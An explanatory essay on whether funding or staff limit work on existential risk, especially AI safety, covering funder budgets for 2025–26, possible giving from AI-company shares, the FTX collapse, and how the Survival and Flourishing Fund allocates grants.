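# Whether Money Limits Work on Existential Risk, and What a Lack of Funding Says About a Proposal

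## What it means for money to limit the work

Work on existential risk aims to lower the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. Private donors pay for much of it, and people close to the grant-making disagree about whether more money would now buy more work. Luke Muehlhauser works at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of work on the dangers of advanced AI. In May 2026 he wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that for each grant reviewer his organisation failed to hire, millions of dollars would usually "just sit in an account" for another year. The blogger Scott Alexander replied by naming five organisations that he said could absorb an extra $10 million.

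The two statements sound contradictory. Whether they are depends on whose money is in question and on what else the work needs.

### The risks, the work and who pays for it

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life early or to drastically and permanently destroy its potential. The second half covers a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a future in which people survive under a dismal order that nobody can undo. A 2022 act in the U.S. Code defines existential risk more narrowly, counting only outcomes that end in human extinction. The act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events grave enough to significantly harm civilisation, or set it back, on a global scale. Its examples of threats include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid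 impacts, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and emerging technologies.

A catastrophe can be far less severe than an existential one. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a catastrophe, and if no advanced society ever recovered from it, it would also be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. The same project often helps guard against both. For example, a system that detects a new pathogen early is useful however bad the outbreak might have become.

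The work is varied. Technical researchers test whether AI systems deceive their developers and look for ways to control systems that do. Policy staff draft rules and advise officials, while advocates try to win public and political support. Training programmes bring newcomers into the field. Biosecurity groups work to detect and contain outbreaks, and nuclear specialists arrange unofficial talks between experts from rival states.

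Most of the private money goes to risks from AI. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 directory, lists eleven sources of grants for that area alone. Coefficient Giving mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The Long-Term Future Fund pools gifts from many donors and makes small grants to individuals and new projects. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy people on where to give. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI. AI companies also employ their own safety researchers, and governments pay for some research and testing, as Britain does through its AI Security Institute.

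### When an input binds

The idea of a binding constraint comes from economics. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) addresses which reforms a slow-growing country should attempt first, since no government can attempt them all. It assigns each distortion in an economy a number, λ (lambda), for the welfare gained by reducing that distortion slightly, ignoring side effects on other markets. If a constraint does not bind, its λ is zero. The paper advises governments to start with the distortion that has the largest λ, which may not be the largest distortion. For example, a country that taxes foreign borrowing heavily may gain almost nothing from abolishing the tax if its firms see few investments worth borrowing for.

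In charitable work, too, a binding constraint is the input whose increase would raise output now, while more of the other inputs would add little. The relevant measure is marginal value, the good that the next dollar, person or hour would do. Average value can mislead, because a laboratory may have done excellent research with its first $5 million and have no use for a sixth million.

If a funder has $100 million to give this year and ten reviewers who can each investigate and place $5 million in grants, it will place $50 million and leave the other $50 million unspent. An eleventh reviewer would raise the total to $55 million, while an extra $10 million in the budget would leave it at $50 million. With a budget of B million dollars and R reviewers, the funder places the smaller of B and 5R million dollars.

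This remains true until there are twenty reviewers, when 5R reaches 100 and no money is idle. At that point, adding either a reviewer or $10 million without the other would not increase the amount given away. Twenty-one reviewers could give away half of the new $10 million. Twenty-two could give away all of it, and money would then be the binding constraint.

Real inputs are less rigid than this. Reviewers can spend less time investigating each grant, or make larger grants, with some loss of care. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published later in 2026, reports both changes but still names staff time as the main limit on doing more. Money can also buy staff, up to a point, so the useful question is how much money it takes to replace a missing staff member.

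The careers charity 80,000 Hours built its definition around that rate of exchange. Its *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) defines a cause as short of a given kind of worker if one more such worker, on a salary, would bring much more progress than a donation equal to the salary. The word "much" makes this a matter of degree. The charity asked four professors of biomedicine how much annual funding they would trade for an especially good researcher. The lowest answer was about £100,000, and two professors gave figures in the millions. Four answers are too few to settle anything about biomedicine, but they suggest that informed people in one field can disagree widely about how much funding a good researcher is worth.

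Higher salaries help less than one might expect. *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, by 80,000 Hours, gives the example of an organisation with ten equally paid staff that raises pay by 10 per cent to attract one more person. If each earns $100,000 and fairness requires the same raise for everyone, the new colleague costs $110,000 in salary and another $100,000 in raises, about twice the going rate in total. If few people have the right training yet, a higher offer may only move a specialist from one employer to another.

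Inputs other than money and staff can run short. 80,000 Hours also listed new ideas, public support, political capital, coordination, community building, logistics and management. An organisation can lack both money and a certain kind of specialist, or it can lack neither. Several organisations in the charity's 2018 survey reported that neither held them back.

Whether money limits the work can also change quickly, so a diagnosis from one year is a poor guide to the next. In 2015 80,000 Hours expected suitable people to remain scarcer than money for years. By 2023 *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now*, a forum post about research on making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, described a reversal within a month or two. One new grant round had drawn far more promising applications than it could pay for, and the Long-Term Future Fund reportedly could not afford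 all the grants it wanted to make. The post relied mostly on word of mouth, so it is weak evidence about the amounts involved but better evidence that people close to the grants saw the change.

### The funding bar and room for more funding

The ten-reviewer example counts dollars placed, but a funder cares about the good those dollars do, so it may leave money unspent on purpose. Suppose it scores each proposal by the good it expects per dollar, and expects next year's opportunities to score 2. It would decline a proposal that scores 1.5, even though the proposal would do good, because the money could do more later. The funding bar is the expected good per dollar below which a funder declines even proposals it thinks worthwhile. Coefficient Giving said explicitly that it would keep declining many proposals, including good ones, to put its most important bets first.

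A bar of this kind makes "short of money" ambiguous. An applicant that scores 1.5 is short of money in the sense that a grant would let it do useful work, even though the funder has money in the bank. If they disagree, it is about whether the bar should be at 2, which depends on guesses about future opportunities and about how soon the decisive years for these risks will come. Someone who expects those years soon has less reason to save.

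The matching idea for recipients is room for more funding, the additional money an organisation could spend well. GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, assesses this by asking what an additional donation would achieve, regardless of the charity's record. It concluded that Smile Train, which pays for surgery, had enough money for its main programme but too few skilled surgeons. Earmarking a gift does not solve this problem, because a charity that receives $1 million for surgery can move $1 million of its unrestricted money elsewhere.

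Room for more funding is also limited in amount and changes over time. In late 2009 GiveWell found that the health charity VillageReach could use several million dollars over six years. By early 2011 donors had met the short-term need, and about $1.4 million of room remained for the following several years. A donor who still relied on the 2009 figure would have overestimated what the next gift could do, even though nothing had gone wrong at the charity.

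### Four levels at which money can be short

The funder with ten reviewers gains nothing from a larger budget, because it already has $50 million unspent. But an outsider with $1 million who already knows of a good project can pay for it directly, and the marginal value of that gift may be high. So "the field has plenty of money" is poor advice for a donor who knows of a particular gap, unless the large funder was about to fill it anyway.

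An organisation can pay salaries only with money it has already received. If it has candidates ready to start but the funder has too few reviewers to read its application before spring, money is its binding constraint until then. Another organisation with the same budget may have cash but no manager free to supervise new staff, so a grant would change little for it.

A grant that lets one laboratory hire a senior researcher away from another increases that laboratory's capacity but may not increase the field's. MATS Research, part of a programme that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that a lack of senior people to supervise juniors was holding organisations back. Extra money would help the field only to the extent that it produced more such people or let the existing ones supervise more juniors. Even if a list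 of organisations' funding gaps is accurate, their total does not measure how much money the field could absorb, because several organisations may be planning to hire the same person.

Society may spend too little on existential safety even when every existing funder has money left over. Bostrom described existential safety as a global public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from its benefits and one person's benefit does not reduce anyone else's. Economic theory predicts that people will supply too little of such a good, since each supplier, even a large country, gets only a small part of the benefit. The problem is worse than usual for existential safety because most of those who would benefit are not yet alive and cannot pay. This argument explains why governments and markets might neglect existential safety, but it does not show how much they should spend. A government that accepted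 it would also still have to find people to do the work.

Muehlhauser was writing about one funder's ability to place its money, and Alexander about five organisations' ability to use it. Both can be right, because a funder with too few reviewers can have idle money while good projects lack money.

### Why the shortage matters for judging a proposal

A second question follows. When a proposal has found no funder, is that evidence that it is weak?

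80,000 Hours tentatively argued that because money is interchangeable, large funders can easily take the best opportunities first, so what remains for others will tend to be worse. This holds only if those funders have seen the proposals and had the money to pay for the good ones. In a comment on lukeprog's post, Aaron Scher considered whether money and strong applicants were each plentiful or scarce, and judged that the situation at the time was closest to plenty of money and few strong applicants. If he is right, most unfunded proposals are probably weak, though Alexander's list of five suggests there are exceptions.

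The earlier example shows how much depends on the kind of shortage. Suppose the funder receives 200 proposals for $1 million each, half of them strong, and has ten reviewers who judge perfectly but have time to read only ten proposals each. They read 100 proposals, picked at random, and the funder pays for the 50 or so strong ones. Of the 150 left unfunded, about 50 were read and rejected as weak. The other 100 are unread, and about half of those are strong. About a third of the unfunded proposals are therefore strong, compared with half of the original pile, so the lack of a grant is only limited evidence against a proposal.

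With twenty reviewers and the full $100 million, the funder reads every proposal and funds all 100 strong ones, so only weak proposals go unfunded. With twenty reviewers but only $50 million, 50 strong proposals again go unfunded, a third of the unfunded pile, as before. An outsider who knows only that a proposal has no grant can't tell whether the funder was short of reviewers or short of money. But when only money is short, the reviewers have read the 50 strong proposals and can name them to another donor.

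## How much philanthropic money there is, and for which risks

### The boom of 2021 and the collapse of FTX

In the summer of 2021, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, concluded that effective altruism had more money than its people and projects were ready to use. The movement uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways of doing good, and its causes include global health and animal welfare as well as existential risk. Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to these causes, and that this sum had grown by about 37 per cent a year since 2015, much faster than the number of people in the movement. Donors were giving away only around $420 million a year, less than 1 per cent of the total.

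Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues held much of the $46 billion as stakes in FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and related companies. In February 2022 they launched the FTX Future Fund to pay for projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Its staff planned to give at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion, and they had committed about $130 million by the end of June.

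In November customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and FTX could not pay them. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, agreed to return about $27 million it had already received to the bankrupt company's estate.

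The other large fortune behind the field shrank in the same year, because Meta, Facebook's parent company, lost almost two thirds of its stock market value. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, paused most new grants for long-term causes after FTX failed, and resumed them in early 2023 with a higher bar for funding. These losses help explain why people close to the grants were describing a shortage of money by mid-2023.

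Todd measured what donors owned and intended to give, valued at mid-2021 prices. An organisation that hired staff because it expected that money could have been unable to pay them eighteen months later.

### Budgets for AI safety in 2025 and 2026

Giving has since recovered, at least for AI. The table, based on the 2026 directory of AI safety funders, shows roughly how many millions of dollars each funder gave for that work in 2025 and may give in 2026.

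| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | 10 |
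| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | 3 |
| **Total, rounded** | **550** | **1,800** |

The last two funds have not published their recent payouts, so their rows repeat a single yearly estimate. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss non-profit that also supports work on the welfare of AI systems. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. He is also one of the first donors to Lightcone Commons, which opened this year. Schmidt Sciences mainly funds academic research, using part of the fortune of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his wife Wendy. Manifund is a website where applicants post their proposals publicly. BlueDot Impact trains newcomers to AI safety and began making grants in 2026.

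By these figures, the money more than triples in a year, and Coefficient, Longview and the OpenAI Foundation account for over 90% of the increase. But the 2026 column is mostly guesswork. For Longview, the directory's compiler doubled the rise in the running total on Longview's website, which went from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate based on $130 million in announced grants and a plan to give away $1 billion across all its causes. Coefficient's 2025 figure covers only its public grants and includes a fund for catastrophic risks in general.

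The growth does not depend on the least certain of these figures. If Longview moved no more money after June and the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety, the 2026 total would still be near $1.4 billion, about two and a half times the 2025 total. Only a large shortfall at Coefficient would change this conclusion.

Some money also appears in the table twice. Coefficient gives to BlueDot, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, and Lightcone Commons draws on the Long-Term Future Fund. But the overlap can't be large, because even if every dollar in the eight smaller budgets had come from the three biggest, the 2026 total would fall only from $1.8 billion to $1.6 billion.

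Coefficient supplied about 72 per cent of the money in 2025. Its share would fall to about 56 per cent in 2026, even though its giving would rise by $600 million. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025. A little over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient was on track to give $2 billion in 2026, according to Ben Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). If $1 billion of that goes to AI safety, AI safety's share of Coefficient's giving will rise from about two fifths to half.

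The eight smaller funders expect to give about $190 million in total, so a group that needs several million dollars has few realistic alternatives if the three largest funders turn it down.

### What AI company shares may add

A far larger sum may come from the owners of AI companies. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Nan Ransohoff (2026) argued in May that hundreds of billions of dollars in charitable capital would soon become available. Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, added up the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees and got roughly $370 billion, as The Next Web recounts. She assumed that the owners would give away 10 per cent of this each year, or $37 billion, which others often round to $40 billion. Her upper estimate was $100 billion a year, according to *Reflections on “third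 wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth*, an essay that calls all such figures speculative.

Berger compared $40 billion a year to the spending of four or five Gates Foundations, though it would still be less than a tenth of all charitable giving in the United States. Funders may spend $1.8 billion on AI safety in 2026, about a twentieth of that $40 billion.

The biggest part of the $370 billion is the OpenAI Foundation's 26 per cent stake in OpenAI, and estimates of its value have changed a lot within a year. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) gave a figure of $130 billion in January, and by May Ransohoff put the stake at about $220 billion. OpenAI is now looking for investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which would make the stake worth $325 billion. EconoTimes's *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half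 of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that the company had hoped for at least $1.4 trillion in September, but lowered its target when investors showed less interest than it expected. Because OpenAI has put off its stock market listing, the foundation's shares have no public price yet.

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after selling shares at $83 each, according to Cristian Dina's *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026). That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and James Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) valued the pledge at $112 billion at the same price. The shares closed their first day 17 per cent above that price, according to Alina Maria Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).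 A rise or fall of that size changes the pledge's value by about $19 billion, more than ten times what the funders in the table expect to spend on AI safety in all of 2026.

Anthropic's employees are another source of money. About 5,300 of them reportedly hold $232 billion in equity (Sophia Compton, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, 2026). When employees donate shares to charity, Anthropic donates shares too. It matched early employees' gifts three to one, so $1 million in donated shares brought charities $4 million. Roughly half of the staff take part in donation matching, according to Bradley Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026). This gives little idea of how much of the $232 billion will go to charity, because it doesn't show how much each person gives.

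Ransohoff's estimate was made too early to include the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic announced in October. If stockholders approve, the fund will receive 5 per cent of the company's shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing price. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may then raise that stake by 2 percentage points for every 50 per cent by which the company's value rises above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, for example, growth to $2.25 trillion would allow the fund a 7 per cent stake, worth about $158 billion.

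### How much of it may become grants

Hardly any of this wealth can fund work yet. Donors can pledge shares long before anyone can sell them, and can sell them long before choosing a recipient. Anthropic's staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading. If that rule covered all the equity they reportedly hold, it let them sell at most about $23 billion. Pollard reported that many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. OpenAI expects to go public in the first half of 2027.

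Expected money can still affect grants today. In July 2026 Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected considerably more funding for such work in future. A funder with cash can spend it sooner if it believes that others will fund the work later, but if they don't, it will have less left for the following years.

Once the owners can sell their shares, the pace of giving will depend on their habits. Berger debated this in July with Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. Reich pointed out that wealthy people have tended to give away only 1 or 1.5 per cent a year. The law requires private foundations to pay out only 5 per cent of their assets each year, and it sets no minimum for donor-advised funds, which are accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them choose charities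 later. Berger replied that these accounts pay out around 20 per cent a year on average. Reich accepted that rough figure, but noted that some donors empty their accounts within a few years while others leave the money there for life.

The table applies each of these rates to Ransohoff's $370 billion. The last column shows what share of the yearly sum would have to go to AI safety to equal the $1.8 billion expected for 2026.

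| Given away each year | Basis for the rate | Yearly giving | Share equal to $1.8 billion |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1.5% | Reich's upper figure for wealthy donors so far | $5.6 billion | 32% |
| 5% | Legal minimum for private foundations | $18.5 billion | 10% |
| 10% | Ransohoff's assumption | $37 billion | 5% |
| 20% | Berger's average for donor-advised funds | $74 billion | 2% |

At Ransohoff's rate, donors could double the money for AI safety by giving the field one dollar in twenty. At the lowest rate, they would have to give it almost one dollar in three, which is far less likely because they care about many other causes.

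The OpenAI Foundation has started slowly. In March it pledged $1 billion (Fortune, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion*, 2026), which it aims to give by the end of the year. That is less than half of 1 per cent of its $220 billion stake. A young organisation may need time to build up its giving, so the first year is a poor guide to later ones, but the foundation is still far from giving $37 billion a year.

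Reich also saw how the estimate could be too low. Donors who expect AI to transform the world within ten or twenty years have reason to give soon, both because the dangers are near and because a richer world might need less charity. Many of the new donors hold such beliefs. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives had so far managed to give their fortunes away, but that the sense of danger around AI should make the new donors give faster.

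Few owners have said how much they mean to spend on existential risk. The OpenAI Foundation divides its giving between life sciences, AI's economic impact, support for communities and what it calls AI resilience. AI resilience gets about a quarter of the first billion, if the estimate of $250 million is right. This category covers AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models. Anthropic says its fund could, for example, support workers whom AI may displace, while research on AI safety stays inside the company. Large parts of the 5 per cent stake could therefore go to good causes unrelated to human survival.

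The founders and employees can give to any cause. Charities working on extreme poverty and animal welfare are preparing for their gifts, and at least one founder plans to donate to a savings programme for American children. Berger expects donors to follow the advice of organisations like his well under half the time, but he still predicted historically large increases in giving for AI safety. His prediction seems reasonable, since people who have worked at an AI company are more likely than other rich people to know about the risks. But it does not justify counting the $370 billion, or any fixed fraction of it, as money for reducing those risks.

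The new wealth differs from FTX's in important ways. FTX had taken its customers' deposits, whereas Anthropic sells a product that brought in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Dina, and investors now set the price of its shares in an open market. But the new wealth also depends on a few companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic would probably lose value together if investors lost confidence in AI. Tuna and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic too, although they moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025. One advantage for work on AI risk is that the shares should be worth most if AI advances quickly and makes a great deal of money, which is also when many people would think the work most urgent. The value of the shares has no similar link to the danger of nuclear war.

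### Nuclear and biological risk

Work on AI risks has not always received most of the money. Todd estimated that in 2019, donors associated with effective altruism gave about $40 million to this work and about the same to biosecurity. The funders in the first table, a somewhat wider group, gave about fourteen times as much to AI safety in 2025.

Private giving for nuclear security, by contrast, fell. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the field's largest donors, announced in 2021 that it would leave, and it ended its grants over the next few years. Its departure reduced annual philanthropic funding from about $50 million to about $30 million. These figures are approximate because donors define nuclear work differently, but the difference from AI funding is much larger than this uncertainty. In November 2025 Coefficient made a single grant of $36 million to Redwood Research, which studies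 how to keep AI systems under control. Based on estimates for 2026, AI safety would receive about sixty times as much philanthropic money as nuclear security.

Newer donors have replaced part of what was lost. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, focuses its catastrophic risk work on relations between the United States, Russia and China. Its *Reducing global catastrophic risks* reports that members and partners contributed $10.8 million to the programme in 2025, up 277 per cent in a year, which implies just under $3 million the year before. The individual grants are small by the standards of AI safety. One of $250,000 helped to start unofficial talks between American, Chinese and Russian experts, and another of $400,000 paid for research on how to end a nuclear war.

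Besides nuclear work, the programme's $10.8 million funded journalism about AI, AI training for arms control negotiators, and technical experts in policy posts. Part of the sum went into the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests money to make grants later, so the figure shows what donors gave in 2025, not what grantees received.

Philanthropic funding for biosecurity is harder to total. The Gates Foundation and other health funders spend heavily on infectious disease, but most of their grants are for diseases that already kill people every year. Counting all of that money would overstate biosecurity funding, but leaving it all out would miss work that would also help in a catastrophic pandemic, such as developing faster ways to make vaccines. Coefficient is among the few large private donors that concentrate on the worst possible outbreaks, and it announced this year that it would expand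 both that work and its work on AI.

Work on AI and work on biosecurity also increasingly overlap. Someone who studies whether AI systems could help a terrorist design a pathogen is working on both risks. The OpenAI Foundation counts biosecurity as part of AI resilience, so some of the $250 million in the first table will probably pay for defences against disease. The funding gap between the two fields is therefore probably smaller than it looks from the grant labels.

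A small philanthropic budget for nuclear risk does not prove that the next dollar would do more good there. Governments own the weapons and pay for most of the work of securing them, so private donors may have only a few useful things to do. But the difference in budgets affects what a missing grant probably means. The MacArthur Foundation was leaving the whole nuclear field, so a research group that lost its MacArthur money had not necessarily done worse work than before.

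## Where the cut-off falls, and the recommended projects below it

Funders that stay in a field also turn down good work, because they compare each proposal with everything else they could do with the money. This comparison sets a cut-off, which moves when the budget, the other applicants or the funder's expectations change.

### One budget and three projects

Suppose a funder has $5 million, measures good in points and has three applicants. The first dollar given to project A does 10 points of good, and each further $1 million lowers the value of the next dollar by 2 points, so A can use at most $5 million. Project B starts at 6 points and loses 1 point per million, so it can use $6 million. Project C starts at 3 points, also loses 1 per million, and can use $3 million. If x is the amount a project has received so far, in millions of dollars, its next dollar is worth:

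- A: 10 − 2x
- B: 6 − x
- C: 3 − x

Each project asks for all the money it could use, so the requests add up to $14 million.

The funder gives each dollar in turn to the project where it will do the most good. A gets the first $2 million, after which its next dollar is worth 6 points, the same as B's first. The funder then divides the money so that the next dollar is always worth the same at A and B. When the $5 million runs out, A has $3 million, B has $2 million, and another dollar would be worth 4 points at either. C gets nothing, because even its first dollar would be worth only 3 points.

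Those 4 points are the budget's λ, the good that one more dollar would add, and they also set the funding bar.

All three projects are worth funding, but A gets three fifths of its request, B gets a third and C gets nothing. A partial grant doesn't necessarily mean that the funder has doubts about the project. Splitting the money does 31 million points of good, compared with 25 million if the funder had paid for A in full because it was the best project.

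The bar falls as the funder spends more:

| Total spent ($ million) | Funding bar (points per dollar) | A | B | C |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 11.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 14 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

C's chances also depend on which other projects apply. If A had not applied, the funder would have given $4 million of its $5 million to B and $1 million to C. If a second project as good as A had applied, the funder would have needed $8 million just to keep the bar at 4, and C would still have received nothing.

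Real projects rarely have such smooth curves. Some applicants need a minimum sum, such as a researcher's full salary, before they can do anything. A project slightly above the bar can miss out because too little money is left to start it.

### Spending now or saving

The value of a saved dollar depends on how much it earns, whether it will still be useful later and what it will then buy. If r is the yearly return on investments, p is the chance that money will still be able to affect the outcome next year, and v is the value per dollar of next year's last grant, a saved dollar is worth

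p × (1 + r) × v.

Suppose the funder now has $12 million, expects to earn 10 per cent, puts p at 90 per cent and expects v to be 2 points. A saved dollar is worth 0.9 × 1.1 × 2, or about 2 points. The funder therefore stops when the next dollar granted would be worth 2 points, so it spends $9 million and saves $3 million. C gets $1 million of the $3 million it asked for, although the funder could afford the rest.

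If the funder learns that rich new donors will arrive next year, it may expect them to pay for the best projects and leave it with grants worth only 1 point per dollar. A saved dollar is then worth half as much, so the funder spends $11.5 million this year and C's grant doubles. A belief that the decisive years for AI risk are close (short AI timelines) can have a similar effect. If p falls to 50 per cent while v stays at 2, a saved dollar is worth 1.1 points and the funder spends $11.25 million.

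Either belief can also favour saving. A funder that expects much better proposals next year, worth 4 points per dollar at the margin, would spend $5 million and save $7 million. Someone with short timelines might save for a few months if they thought the best opportunities would come just before the decisive period.

In 2026, Coefficient Giving lowered the bar for its global health and wellbeing grants from about 2,000 units of benefit per dollar to about 1,000, using its own unit. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz and Balsa Research, 2026) quotes a Coefficient writer as saying that the lower bar would justify spending $1.7 million for a 1 per cent chance of repealing the Jones Act, an American shipping law, ten years early. A proposal worth 1,500 units per dollar would have failed under the old bar and could pass unchanged under the new one.

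Saved money can also lose value. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80 per cent of their value within two years. One commenter cited an estimate of 10 per cent from the AI model Claude and thought the true figure might be higher. A 10 per cent chance of such a fall lowers the expected value of money held in those companies' shares by 8 per cent, and an estimate of r should allow for that. Chen suspected that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both had much of their wealth exposed to AI. Another commenter thought that funding could matter much less after a crash, in which case the expected loss of good would be smaller than 8 per cent.

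### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund applies this logic with a dozen reviewers instead of one decision-maker. It calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process", and mainly uses it to distribute Tallinn's money. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes how the reviewers' judgements become grants.

Applications to the Survival and Flourishing Fund go first to "speculators", each of whom can make quick "speculation grants" before the main review. An applicant who receives one is guaranteed a place in the round. Reviewers can add other applications themselves but rarely do. The fund reports that over 95 per cent of the applications they evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant.

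The speculation grant works as an advance. If the reviewers later recommend more, the fund pays the difference, and if they recommend less, the applicant keeps the full grant. The Secure AI Project, for example, had a speculation grant of $520,000, but the reviewers recommended only $383,000. Such cases added $0.59 million to the cost of the 2025 round.

Each reviewer then states how the marginal value of a grant to each applicant changes as the grant gets larger. In 2021 reviewers set three numbers for this: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve between them. They also drew a curve for holding money back until a later round, so saving was weighed against funding the applicants. Reviewers discuss the applications and revise their curves as the round goes on.

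Tallinn draws curves too, one for each reviewer. Each curve shows how valuable he thinks it is to let that reviewer direct a first sum of money, and how quickly that value falls as the sum grows. The more he trusts a reviewer, the more money that reviewer directs.

Software combines all these curves. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and has been a reviewer for the fund four times, explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the reviewers in effect take turns, each giving to the remaining opportunity they think is best. Because the calculation is automatic, the fund can rerun it with different budgets or a different split of money between reviewers. Tallinn can still adjust the grants at the end.

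Taking turns gives a different result from averaging the reviewers' scores. Suppose two reviewers direct $2 million each. The first rates the first dollar to project D at 10 points, falling by 2 per million, and thinks project E is worthless. The second rates the first dollar to D at 4 points, falling by 1 per million, and the first dollar to E at 8, falling by 2 per million. When they take turns, the first gives everything to D and the second gives everything to E, so each project gets $2 million. If the software averaged their curves and divided the $4 million accordingly, D would get $2.8 million and E $1.2 million.

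The fund prefers to back projects that excite at least one reviewer, even if others are unimpressed. For example, the three reviewers in one part of the 2025 round accounted for $1.56 million of the $1.61 million recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group. The fund also allocated $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total, through a simulated reviewer whose curves were the average of everyone's.

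### Grants that depend on other donors

Some of the money comes as matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere by a deadline. The recipient chooses the matching rate. At a rate of 1, Tallinn adds a dollar for every outside dollar, and at 0.25 he adds 25 cents. The software rated applicants who accepted such pledges higher because it counted the good that the outside money would do.

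This can leave a recipient with a lot of fundraising to do. FAR AI, a research group, chose a rate of 0.25 for a pledge of $719,000, so it had to raise almost $2.9 million to collect the full amount. The fund lists 29 pledges worth $8.83 million in total. Outside donors would have to give about $15.4 million for the recipients to collect all of it.

The higher evaluation makes sense only if the pledge attracts money that would not otherwise have come. If FAR AI's other donors would have given the same $2.9 million anyway, the pledge achieved no more than an ordinary grant of $719,000.

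### What the 2025 round left out

The reviewers recommended $34.33 million for nearly 90 projects in 2025, while the fund had expected $10–20 million. About $9.7 million of the recommended total was in matching pledges, so recipients could count on roughly $24.6 million regardless of what other donors did.

Six reviewers worked on the main track, three on a fairness track and three on a freedom track. The fund had expected the fairness and freedom reviewers to direct $2–4 million per track, but the fairness reviewers directed $1.8 million and the freedom reviewers directed $13.99 million. Reviewers often supported projects outside their own track, so these sums aren't the amounts the fund spent on each theme. The difference still shows how much an applicant's chances can depend on which reviewers like the project.

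The Survival and Flourishing Fund often grants much more than it estimated. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives estimates and results for the fund's earlier rounds. From late 2019 to 2025, the total exceeded the highest estimate in nine of twelve rounds, sometimes barely, and never fell below the lowest. Tallinn may have been adding money when reviewers found more good projects than he expected, as the funder in the example would if it compared each grant with saving the money. But cautious estimates would produce the same pattern.

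After the 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund also simulated what the reviewers would have done with an extra $5 million or $15 million, and published the results to help other donors find projects. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) has 55 entries, which add up to $4.85 million in the smaller simulation and $14.22 million in the larger one. The fund left out additions that were both below $100,000 and below a tenth of the applicant's request. This table lists the six largest entries under the name of the organisation that would receive the money.

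| Recipient | With $5 million more | With $15 million more |
|---|---:|---:|
| METR | $220,000 | $1,210,000 |
| SecureBio | $780,000 | $950,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $90,000 | $840,000 |
| Manifold for Charity | $580,000 | $780,000 |
| FAR AI | $250,000 | $610,000 |
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | $360,000 | $510,000 |

METR tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, SecureBio works on biosecurity, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund does advocacy. Manifold for Charity runs Manifund.

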